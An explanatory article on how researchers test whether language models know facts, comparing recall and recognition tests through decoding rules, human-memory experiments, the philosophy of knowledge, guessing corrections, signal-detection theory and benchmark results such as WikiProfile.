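# Recognition versus free recall as tests of whether a language model knows a fact

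## Two ways of testing whether a model knows a fact

A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and users can ask for those facts without giving it a document or a search tool. Researchers have two main kinds of test for which facts a model knows. A recall test asks the model a question to answer in its own words. A recognition test shows the model the correct answer, either alone or among several options, and asks it to confirm or choose. Models sometimes pass the recognition test and fail the recall test on the same fact, which leaves it unclear whether they know it. Psychologists found the same disagreement between the two tests in people in the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

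The English band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, opens with this example as a recall question: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A four-option version adds a list containing Oasis and three wrong options, or distractors, such as Blur, Pulp and the Stone Roses. A yes-or-no version would be "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The test would also need questions whose correct answer is no, because otherwise a model that always answered yes would get full marks.

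Calderon and colleagues also test a model by giving it the source passage up to just before the answer and letting it continue. The passage lists no candidate answers, but it is a strong hint. They treat a correct continuation as evidence that the fact is encoded, meaning that the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) hold it in some form. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines recall as retrieving an encoded fact without outside cues. The direction of the question also matters. A model may correctly answer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but fail to say who first played there, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse.

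### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a decoding rule picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

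where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question should always bring the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts can differ. A setting called the temperature controls how much they differ. At 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

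The choice of rule can decide whether a model passes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the correct answer is "Oasis" and a model gives it a 35% probability as a single token. The model gives 50% to "The", which begins the names of several other Manchester bands: the Stone Roses (20%), the Smiths (15%) and the Fall (15%). Greedy decoding picks "The", continues with "Stone Roses", and is wrong every time, even though Oasis is the most probable complete answer. Sampling at temperature 1 gives Oasis in about 35% of attempts. Over eight attempts, the model has a 97% chance of naming Oasis at least once, but only about an 11% chance of naming it in more than half of them.

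Researchers use different thresholds for deciding whether a model can recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues sample eight responses at temperature 1 and pass the model on a question when more than half of the gradable responses are correct. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, ask models to name a word from its definition and count a failure only when the right word appears neither in one greedy answer nor in any of 20 samples. Even then, the model might still produce the word with more samples. A word with a 10% chance per draw has a 35% chance of not appearing in 10 samples and a 12% chance of not appearing in 20. Twenty misses show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance per draw is below about 14%.

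Multiple choice can also be scored in two ways. The tester can label the options with letters and mark the letter that the model writes, or compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the highest as the model's choice. In the invented example, the model would pass by the second method because Oasis has a probability of 35% and the Stone Roses 20%, although the same probabilities made it fail under greedy decoding. Comparing probabilities is biased against longer options, because their probabilities are products of more numbers below one. Testers often correct for this by averaging the log probability over the option's tokens. The letter method avoids this bias but also tests whether the model can connect a letter with the text beside it, which is a separate small skill.

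In a yes-or-no test, a tester can similarly either read the word the model writes or use P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

### Four possible outcomes

If a tester gives a model both kinds of test on one fact, there are four possible results.

| | Passes the recognition test | Fails the recognition test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the recall test** | Recognised and produced | Produced but not recognised |
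| **Fails the recall test** | Recognised but not produced | Neither recognised nor produced |

For the bottom row, Xia and colleagues call a word that the model recognises but does not produce a "recognition-positive failure", and one that it neither recognises nor produces a "recognition-negative failure". In their data, it is uncommon for a model to produce a word but fail to recognise it. When six models took a four-option test on words they had named in at least 6 of 20 samples, they recognised 98 to 99% of the English words and 87 to 95% of the Chinese words.

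Guessing can make a model appear to recognise a fact it doesn't know. A model with no information about a question picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time and answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. With a single trial per fact, many facts that the model neither recognises nor produces would be recorded in the table as recognised but not produced. Xia and colleagues therefore move the correct option through all four positions and require at least three correct choices out of four, which independent blind guesses would achieve about 5% of the time. They exclude words that a model picks in exactly two of the four positions, and words that appear in only one to five of the 20 samples. How a fact is classified depends partly on where the tester sets these thresholds.

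A model's knowledge boundary, the line between the facts it is counted as knowing and those it is not, also depends on the test. The boundary includes the top row of the table under a recall test and the left-hand column under a recognition test. If a model can pick Oasis from a list but cannot name it without one, the Oasis fact falls inside the recognition boundary but outside the recall boundary. A developer who wants a model to abstain (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") on whatever it does not know has to choose a boundary first.

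Tests also differ in how they handle abstentions. The four-option test of Xia and colleagues does not let a model decline to answer. Calderon and colleagues let a model decline an open question, but they exclude abstentions from its grade, which is the number of correct responses divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. A model that declined seven times out of eight and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade for that question. This has little effect on their results, because fewer than 5% of the responses in their data are neither correct nor incorrect, but it would inflate the grade of a model that abstained more often.

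### The distinction in human memory

The standard terms for distinguishing what is in memory from what can be retrieved come from a classroom experiment. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) report on 929 high-school students who heard lists of words under category headings (weapons: bomb, cannon; crimes: treason, theft). Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on a sheet of numbered lines, and the other half did the same on a sheet that also listed the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the category names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so they must have had the same amount in memory when the test began, and the difference must have come from retrieval. Tulving and Pearlstone called the words in storage *available* and the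 words a person could retrieve under the test conditions *accessible*.

Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether the students with category names could simply have been guessing, using a 24-word list on which the names had helped relatively little. From free-association norms, they expected lucky guesses to add 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was more than ten times as large.

They deliberately used category names instead of a recognition test. In a recognition test, a person sees the whole word and only has to say whether it was on the list, which may be possible without remembering enough to reproduce the word. They considered comparisons of recognition with recall "only partly relevant" to the question. The same caution applies to language models. To pick Oasis from four names, a model needs only enough information to prefer it to the other three, which may be less than it would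 need to write the name unprompted.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, had used recognition a year earlier to test whether people can tell which of their forgotten answers are still in memory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the procedure. People first tried to answer general questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they could not recall, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and then they took a multiple-choice test (Pluto, Venus, Earth, Jupiter). In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that these feelings of knowing were fairly accurate. Nelson and colleagues report that, across the many later studies, such judgments were reliably more accurate than chance but far from perfect. They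 attribute some of the error to the recognition test, since a person can choose the right option by luck or by ruling out the others.

The tip of the tongue is a narrower state. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, also from 1966, Brown and McNeill read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who felt that a word was about to come to them wrote down what they could about it. In the 233 cases where the student turned out to have a known word in mind, the guess at its first letter was right 57% of the time. Words that students offered as similar only in meaning shared the target's first letter in just 8% of cases. Brown and McNeill considered tip-of-the-tongue words a small part of all the words that people know but fail to recall, and they accepted later recognition as proof of knowing. A word can therefore belong in the "recognised but not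 produced" cell without having been on the tip of the tongue.

Human recall varies from one attempt to the next, much as a model's does under sampling. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving tested people on the same list three times in a row, and only about half of the words were recalled in all three tests.

Xia and colleagues take their human comparison from *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016), in which 25 students in Norway answered 63 general-knowledge questions. When the students could not recall an answer, they picked it from four options 33.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The difference is statistically solid but small. If a person either recognises an answer outright or guesses evenly among the four options, a score of *s* means that the person recognises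 a share (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the unrecalled answers, which here is about 12%.

Other studies found much higher recognition of answers that people had failed to recall. The 32 students whom Nelson and colleagues tested scored 49% on such answers, or about 32% after the same correction. Umanath, Coane and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, asked younger and older adults about news events and let them reply "I don't remember" or "I don't know". On a later four-option test, participants chose correctly 62% of the time where they had said they did not remember and 42% where they had said they did not know. Differences in question difficulty probably explain part of the spread. Norman's students recalled only 16% of the answers at the first attempt, while Nelson's recalled 41%, and people cannot recognise a fact they have never met. The figure of 33.7%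 is at the low end of a wide human range, and Xia and colleagues did not give their own test to people, so they can use it only as a rough marker.

In all of these experiments recognition picks up answers that recall misses. But Tulving had already found that people can sometimes recall words they fail to recognise, so recall is not simply a stricter version of recognition. In his experiment *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 word pairs until they could get through the list perfectly twice, then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words in a recognition test. In 1973 Tulving and Donald Thomson made the effect famous as the recognition failure of recallable words. In experiments of this type a person studies a pair such as "glue" and "chair", later fails to pick out "chair" as a word from the list, and then recalls it when given "glue".

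The same can happen with general knowledge. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, tested 54 people on famous surnames with no study phase, and they failed to recognise 53.4% of the names that they later recalled from a cue. He concluded that retrieval depends critically on the cues a person gets. The effect nearly disappears for names that only one famous person has, such as Kierkegaard. Many answers to factual questions are similarly unique, so Muter's figure is a poor guide to how often the effect would occur with such questions. The study does establish that passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other, since even a person who can recall an answer in their own words may fail to recognise it in a different setting.

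### From blanks to short answers

Early tests of factual knowledge in language models used fill-in-the-blank sentences. In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave models such as BERT, which had learned to predict missing words, sentences like "Dante was born in ___" and checked how highly they ranked the right word. This tested recall, because the models were given no options to choose from, but only narrowly, because the answer had to be a single token. Researchers then took questions from reading-comprehension sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions and removed the accompanying documents, so the model had to answer "closed-book".

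Multiple choice spread from 2020 with MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The format was practical because a program can mark a letter without judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing. Short answers became popular again once language models could grade them. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so that an abstention no longer counts the same as a mistake. Calderon and colleagues also use a language model to grade open answers, and they test every fact in their benchmark in both open and four-option form.

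## What counts as knowing, and why choosing an answer can be easier than producing it

Suppose a model always picks Oasis from a list of four bands but never names the band when asked without options. It may seem to know the fact, because it could hardly keep choosing correctly without some information about Oasis. It may also seem not to know it, because the tester supplied the answer and the model only had to select it. Or perhaps whether it knows depends on which options it is given or what the knowledge is for. Philosophers have defended versions of all three positions about people, and test theory has formulas for how much a list of options helps.

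### Three positions

Recall can fail for reasons that have little to do with the fact. In the invented Oasis example, greedy decoding produced the Stone Roses even though Oasis was the most probable complete answer. Wording can have a similar effect. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. If every failed recall counted as ignorance, this model would both know and not know the capital of Germany. A recognition test removes some of these obstacles because the model no longer has to produce the words. People likewise say they know a name that they cannot recall, and Brown and McNeill accepted later recognition as proof that they did.

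This is a good reason not to infer ignorance from a failed recall, but a weaker reason to infer knowledge from a passed recognition test, because the test may have been easy. People who answer "don't know" also don't always have partial knowledge. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* reports little sign of it, although the people whom Umanath and colleagues tested did better than chance after giving such answers.

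One argument for requiring unaided recall is that partial knowledge can be enough to pick the right answer from a list. A person who knows only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester can rule out Blur, from London, and Pulp, from Sheffield, then guess between Oasis and the Stone Roses. That gives them a 50% chance of passing without knowing anything about Oasis's first gig. Another, more practical argument is that someone who asks a model for a fact usually cannot list the right answer among the options, so the model's ability to pick it from a list does not help them.

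But recall tests also give cues, such as the words "famous band", "first gig" and "Boardwalk" in the question about Oasis. Anyone who counts only unaided recall as knowing has to specify which question the model must answer, in which direction (because of the reversal curse), and under which decoding rule. They must also accept that a person with a name on the tip of their tongue doesn't know it until it comes to them, which is not how most people use the word "know".

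Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, argues that knowing depends on the question and its alternatives. Suppose George W. Bush is on television. Almost any viewer can know whether it is Bush or the singer Janet Jackson, but far fewer can know whether it is Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian who impersonates him. Both questions have the same true answer, "Bush is on television". If knowing the answer meant only knowing that proposition, a viewer who knew the answer to the first question would also know the answer to the second. Schaffer concludes that knowledge relates a person to a proposition *as the answer to a particular question*. He adds that anyone who has written a multiple-choice exam will recognise the effect, since a student may know the answer only when the other options are easy to rule out.

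Schaffer writes that "All questions are multiple-choice questions". Even an open question such as "Who is on television?" has a set of possible answers, which the context supplies without anyone listing them. On this view, a recall test and a four-option test on Oasis would both be choice tests, with lists of very different lengths, and a model could know the answer to one and not the other without contradiction.

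*Alternative questions and knowledge attributions* offers a different reading of the television case, in which the viewer has only a partial answer. A viewer who cannot tell Bush from Ferrell may know that Janet Jackson is not on television without knowing who is. On this reading, passing a recognition test counts for less, because a model that chooses by elimination would also have only a partial answer. A drawback of Schaffer's view is that it provides no general way to say whether a model knows a fact, which a developer needs if the model is to decline questions beyond its knowledge.

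### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford gave the best-known example of someone who answers correctly while feeling that he is guessing. Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says he knows no English history. Jean hesitates, needs prompts and is fairly certain his answers are wrong, yet he gets five out of ten right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. When Tom tells him that date is correct, Jean supposes he picked it up on a Shakespeare course. Radford thought Jean knew the date, because he remembered it, but did not believe it. Most philosophers disagree with Radford that someone can know something without believing it.

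David Armstrong replied in 1969 that the case was too unclear to test a theory with. Radford answered, almost twenty years later, that perhaps it was a clear case. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried to get past this disagreement by asking non-philosophers. In their version, Kate has studied the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before the exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as what feels to her like a guess. Of thirty passers-by at the University of Wisconsin asked whether Kate *knew* the date, 87% said yes. Of another thirty asked whether she *believed* it, 37% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity to get things right, while belief is a tendency to think and act accordingly, so Kate still knows the date even if panic has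 briefly removed her belief.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, defend the traditional view. They say that Kate does believe the date, in the sense that the information is available to her mind, and that panic masks this belief much as packaging keeps a fragile glass from shattering when it is hit. When they reworded the survey to bring out this sense of belief, the answers this time agreed with the traditional view.

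These two pairs of philosophers disagree about whether Kate believes the date, but both accept that she knows it. If the same reasoning applies to language models, low confidence in a correct answer does not by itself show that the model lacks the fact. Radford's original Jean is a harder case because, as Ambardekar notes, it is unclear whether Jean has good enough evidence to know anything. If Jean's doubts are reasonable, they may undermine his knowledge, and if they are not, his irrationality makes it odd to say that he knows. Ambardekar prefers the case of a student who works out 1603 from clues in two textbooks, writes it down because she has to write something, and withholds judgement until she has been to the library. He argues that she knows the date anyway. If so, a cautious model that declines to answer a question might also know the answer.

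The cases of Jean and Kate support recognition tests less than they first appear to, because both people produce the answer. Someone who thinks knowledge requires recall can agree that Kate knows the date. The two positions would disagree only if Kate left the line blank and then picked 1603 from a list. Rose and Schaffer's account could extend to that case, since they expect Kate to recall the date once she calms down, perhaps later the same day. For a model, the equivalent would be producing the name in response to a reworded prompt, or in one of several more samples, without the prompt supplying it. If no such method ever worked, it would be harder to maintain that something was merely blocking the fact.

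Rose and Schaffer also say that Kate knows the date only if she didn't get it by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when she fills in a blank and hundreds of years are possible, but it could easily explain one when she chooses from four options.

### Five definitions applied to language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. Under one, knowing something means having a true belief, accepting what follows from it, and believing nothing that contradicts it. Another requires a true belief with a justification, which a model might supply by giving correct reasoning or a researcher might trace to the training data. A third requires that the belief come from aiming at the truth. Under the pragmatic definition, the belief must usually lead to correct predictions about related matters.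 The last treats knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief and other parts. For a model, Fierro and colleagues translate this as having the fact in a "knowledge bank", a component that nobody has yet found.

They tested some of these definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know the fact by the strict true-belief definition. It does know it by the justification definition, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain. It also knows it by the pragmatic definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for nearly all mammals. The strict verdict seems harsh, because many people would give the same four answers,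 and few would conclude from this that they do not know what a platypus is.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition that requires aiming at the truth was the most popular, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. Justified true belief came next, at 47% and 57%. The pragmatic definition is close to how researchers test models, but 60% of the philosophers rejected it. When asked whether language models knew anything at the time, 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said yes. When asked whether such models could know anything in theory, 24% and 55% did.

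None of the five definitions settles whether a model has to recall a fact or only recognise it. The platypus questions were all yes-or-no, which makes them closer to recognition tests, while much of the research that Fierro and colleagues review tested recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Their definition of belief is compatible with both kinds of test. They count a model as believing a statement when its confidence in it is high relative to the alternatives, such as Berlin relative to Hamburg. Some researchers go further and define knowledge by how consistently a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. But someone still has to decide which wrong answers to include, which is the point of Schaffer's example of Bush and Will Ferrell.

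### Correcting a score for guessing

The oldest way of getting from a multiple-choice score to an amount of knowledge divides the questions into two groups. The test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. The expected score *s* is then

s = k + (1 − k) / m

and solving for *k* gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

A score of 80% on four-option questions gives k = (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 73%. Lucky guesses on the remaining 27% of the questions add about 7 percentage points. Examiners can get the same result by subtracting 1/(m − 1) points for every wrong answer. With 80 right and 20 wrong out of 100, that is 80 − 20/3, again about 73. Frary (2025), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that examinees under this scheme should leave a question blank only if they can't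 rule out any of the options.

That advice shows the weakness of the formula, which doesn't account for partial knowledge. A model that knows none of the answers but can always eliminate two of the four options scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the facts. The formula can also underestimate knowledge. If a model knows 80% of the answers and is confidently wrong about the rest, it never guesses, but the formula still lowers its score from 80% to 73%. If a model chooses tempting distractors so often that it scores only 10%, the formula estimates that it knows minus 20% of the facts.

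*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces complaints of this kind to 1920, when the true-or-false version of the correction was introduced. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) calls the idea that examinees either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". He kept the penalty for wrong answers, but proposed a different assumption under which it still works better than counting correct answers. The correction remains a handy way to remove the most obvious effect of chance, but *k* is not a count of the facts a model could produce.

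### One memory strength, several test results

Signal-detection theory replaces the two groups with a continuous scale. Each candidate answer has a strength, which is how right it seems to the test-taker, whether a person or a model. The strengths of wrong answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength of the right answer follows the same curve, shifted upwards by d′ ("d-prime"). The test-taker chooses the strongest candidate on the list.

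If the strength of the right answer is x, a given wrong answer is weaker with probability Φ(x), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. All m − 1 wrong answers are weaker with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). The right answer has strength x with density φ(x − d′), where φ is the height of the standard curve. Adding up over every possible x gives the chance of a correct choice:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

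Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, computed this integral and found a simple approximation accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. It is Φ((d′ − a)/b), where a and b depend on the number of options. For four options, a is 0.839 and b is 1.255, so d′ = 2 gives Φ(0.93), or 82%. For 1,000 options, a is 3.239 and b is 1.059, so the same d′ gives Φ(−1.17), or 12%. The last column below shows each score after the guessing correction.

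| Candidates (m) | Correct choices when d′ = 2 | Share "known" after the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 4 | 82% | 76% |
| 8 | 71% | 67% |
| 100 | 32% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |

If an open question amounts to a choice among 1,000 candidates, a memory strong enough to score 82% on a four-option test scores 12% on a recall test. With more wrong candidates, there is a greater chance that at least one will seem stronger than the right answer. The gap can therefore arise without a second store of facts that only recognition can reach, or any fault in retrieval. Correcting for guessing does not remove it, because the correction treats each fact as either known or unknown, while memory strength is graded. Even very strong memories show the gap. Green and Dai find that a 60% success rate with 1,000 candidates takes a d′ of 3.50, and a test-taker with that d′ would score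 about 98% with four.

The formula assumes that the strengths are independent, as Knoblauch notes in *dprime.mAFC*, the documentation for a program that does these calculations. This means that one wrong answer's strength carries no information about another's, which is rarely true of answers to factual questions. If a model has a weak grasp of music, its strengths for the Smiths and the Fall may both be high or both be low. Such related wrong answers act like a smaller number of independent ones, so for the same d′ the true chance of success on an open question would be higher than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally strong on average, so it overestimates the chance of success when an open question has a few very strong wrong answers. If every wrong option in a four-option question were one unit stronger, the effective d′ would fall from 2 to 1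 and the score from 82% to 55%.

A language model's probabilities for a fixed question and wording do not vary from one run to the next, so the bell curves are best read as describing variation across many questions. Nobody knows how many candidates an open question has, so 1,000 is only an illustration. The theory also assumes that the test-taker can compare all 1,000 without having to search for them, whereas a person trying to recall a name may never think of the right one. Under this formula, a longer list can never raise the score, so the formula cannot explain experiments like Tulving's, in which people recalled words that they had failed to recognise.

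### A right answer in third place

The same effect can appear in the probabilities for a single question. Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each city name is one token. The model's probabilities for its next token (invented for this example) are Sydney 55%, Melbourne 25%, Canberra 5%, Perth 1%, Adelaide 0.6%, and Hobart 0.4%. The remaining 13% is spread over other tokens, none of them above 5%.

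Canberra is the model's third most likely answer. Greedy decoding always produces Sydney. Sampling at temperature 1 produces Canberra once in 20 attempts on average, so a tester who takes eight samples and requires more than half to be right will almost certainly fail the model.

Now the tester offers Canberra, Perth, Adelaide and Hobart, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. The four options have a combined probability of 7%. Canberra accounts for 5 of those 7 percentage points, a 71% share, so the model passes. The model hasn't changed, but the tester has left out the two answers that were more probable than Canberra. If Sydney replaces Hobart, Canberra's share drops to about 8%, and the model fails the recognition test too.

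This calculation is exact only when the tester scores each option as a continuation of the bare question. If the prompt includes the options, the model calculates new probabilities based on all four names, and their proportions may shift. The list can then act as a cue that makes the right answer more probable, in addition to removing rivals.

Both tests give accurate information about this model. It has some information about the capital, since it gives Canberra more probability than three other Australian cities, but it makes a serious mistake in giving Sydney eleven times as much probability as Canberra. The three positions differ on whether this counts as knowing the capital. It would count under a recognition test with easy distractors but not under a recall test. Schaffer could say that the model knows whether the capital is Canberra or Perth but not whether it is Canberra or Sydney.

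### From judging answers to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that connects a model's errors in generating answers with its errors in judging them. They argue informally that producing a valid answer is in some sense harder than judging whether an answer is valid, because a model that generates must implicitly decide whether each possible response is valid.

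For the theorem they turn the model into a judge. The test is half real examples from the training text, which they assume to be free of mistakes, and half wrong responses drawn uniformly at random from all the plausible wrong ones. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible wrong responses. (If that number differs between questions, they use the smallest.) Writing err for the probability that the model generates an error and err_judge for the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, they show that

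err ≥ 2 × err_judge − max|V| / min|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The first correction is the largest |V| across all questions divided by the smallest |E|. The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lies above the threshold.

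A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time and δ is 2%, the model must generate errors at least 57% of the time. A true-or-false question has only one wrong response, so the first correction is at least 1 and the bound is useless.

The proof is short for a single question with N wrong responses. Half the test examples are valid and half are wrong, so twice the judge's error rate equals the share of valid examples it rejects plus the share of wrong responses it accepts.

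- Each wrong response that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/N. The share of wrong responses accepted is therefore no larger than the total probability that the model gives to them.
- The share of training examples below the threshold exceeds the share of the model's output there by at most δ. That output consists of wrong responses and of valid responses with a probability of at most 1/N each, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/N.

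Adding the two parts, twice the judging error is at most err + |V|/N + δ, which rearranges into the theorem.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small for a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining should already have made that improvement. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, has a different goal and may leave δ large. The bound is therefore more informative about pretrained models than about finished chatbots.

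They also prove a version without δ for questions with exactly one right answer among C options: err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt, where opt is the lowest judging error that any model of the same kind could achieve with any threshold. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. It can therefore do no better than 50% when judging "her mind" and "his mind" as endings, and with C = 2 the bound implies that it completes at least half of such sentences wrongly.

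So a model that judges poorly must also generate poorly, as long as the corrections are small, but a model that generates poorly may still judge well. For example, a model might give someone's correct birthday a 5% probability and a single wrong date 95%, where the training text always has the correct date. The threshold is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The judge accepts the correct date and rejects every wrong date except the one with 95%, so it is wrong about 0.14% of the time. Asked for the birthday, the same model is wrong in 95% of samples. Miscalibration does not explain this gap, because all of the training text and all of the model's output lie above the threshold, which makes δ zero. The theorem permits the gap because twice the judge's error rate is 1/364 and the first correction is 2/364, so the lower bound on the generation error rate falls just below zero.

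The judge does well here because random wrong dates are easy distractors, like Perth and Hobart. If the tester instead drew the wrong dates from the model's own answers, the favourite would come up every time and the judge would always accept it, so the judge's error rate would rise to 50%.

The judge in the theorem is a threshold that a researcher applies to the model's probabilities. When a tester instead asks "Is this person's birthday 4 January?", the model generates a new response, and the proof does not guarantee that this response will agree with the probability the model gave to the date. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that produces a fact and then fails to recognise it.

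## How large the gap is when the same facts are tested both ways

In February 2026 Calderon and colleagues published a study that tested 13 models on the same facts in several forms, with more than four million graded responses. When the strongest models saw the passage leading up to the answer, they could complete nearly every fact. Without the passage, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts unless they could first generate intermediate text, known as thinking. The passage does not contain the answer, so this is not quite a comparison of recognition with recall. Studies that remove the options from multiple-choice exam questions come closer, and in most of them average scores drop by about 20 to 35 percentage points.

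### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose facts that were hard to guess but had only one answer that fitted the preceding text, and wrote ten questions about each. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search found more than one right answer to any of its questions. They also inspected 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

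One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions about it are:

- Two encoding questions, which supply the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name. In one the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about who the bassist was.
- Two direct questions, which ask for the bassist without the passage. One stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language.
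- Two reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band, again in two wordings.
- Four multiple-choice questions, which repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of the encoding questions, and as known only if it passes all four open questions without the passage. The standard for encoding is looser because one success with the passage is enough to show that the fact is encoded, while a failure may be an accident, for example because a chatbot continues the passage with some other true statement. The standard for knowledge is stricter because they think knowledge should not depend on a question's wording or direction. They turn thinking off for the encoding questions so that a model cannot reason its way to a fact it has not stored.

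The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
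| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fall to 11% and 12%. The newest models in the study date from the end of 2025, so they are about a year old.

Gemma 3 is a family of Google models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts that the model has not encoded falls from 85% to 23%, while the share that it has encoded but cannot recall, even with thinking, rises from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model does not necessarily improve its recall. But the largest model has also encoded more than five times as many facts as the smallest, so there are many more facts it can fail to recall. The share of encoded facts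 that the models recall without thinking rises with size, from 6% for the smallest to 24%, 37% and 47% for the larger ones.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules

Passing one of two questions is easier than passing all four, so the rules could create a gap even if the passage made no difference. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, with or without the passage. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and all four open questions 66% of the time (0.9⁴). GPT-5's actual figures are close to these, at 95% and 62%.

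Independence is an extreme assumption, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. If a model always passed all the questions about a fact or failed them all, the rules would create no gap. The asymmetry could therefore account for anything from none of the gap to nearly all of it.

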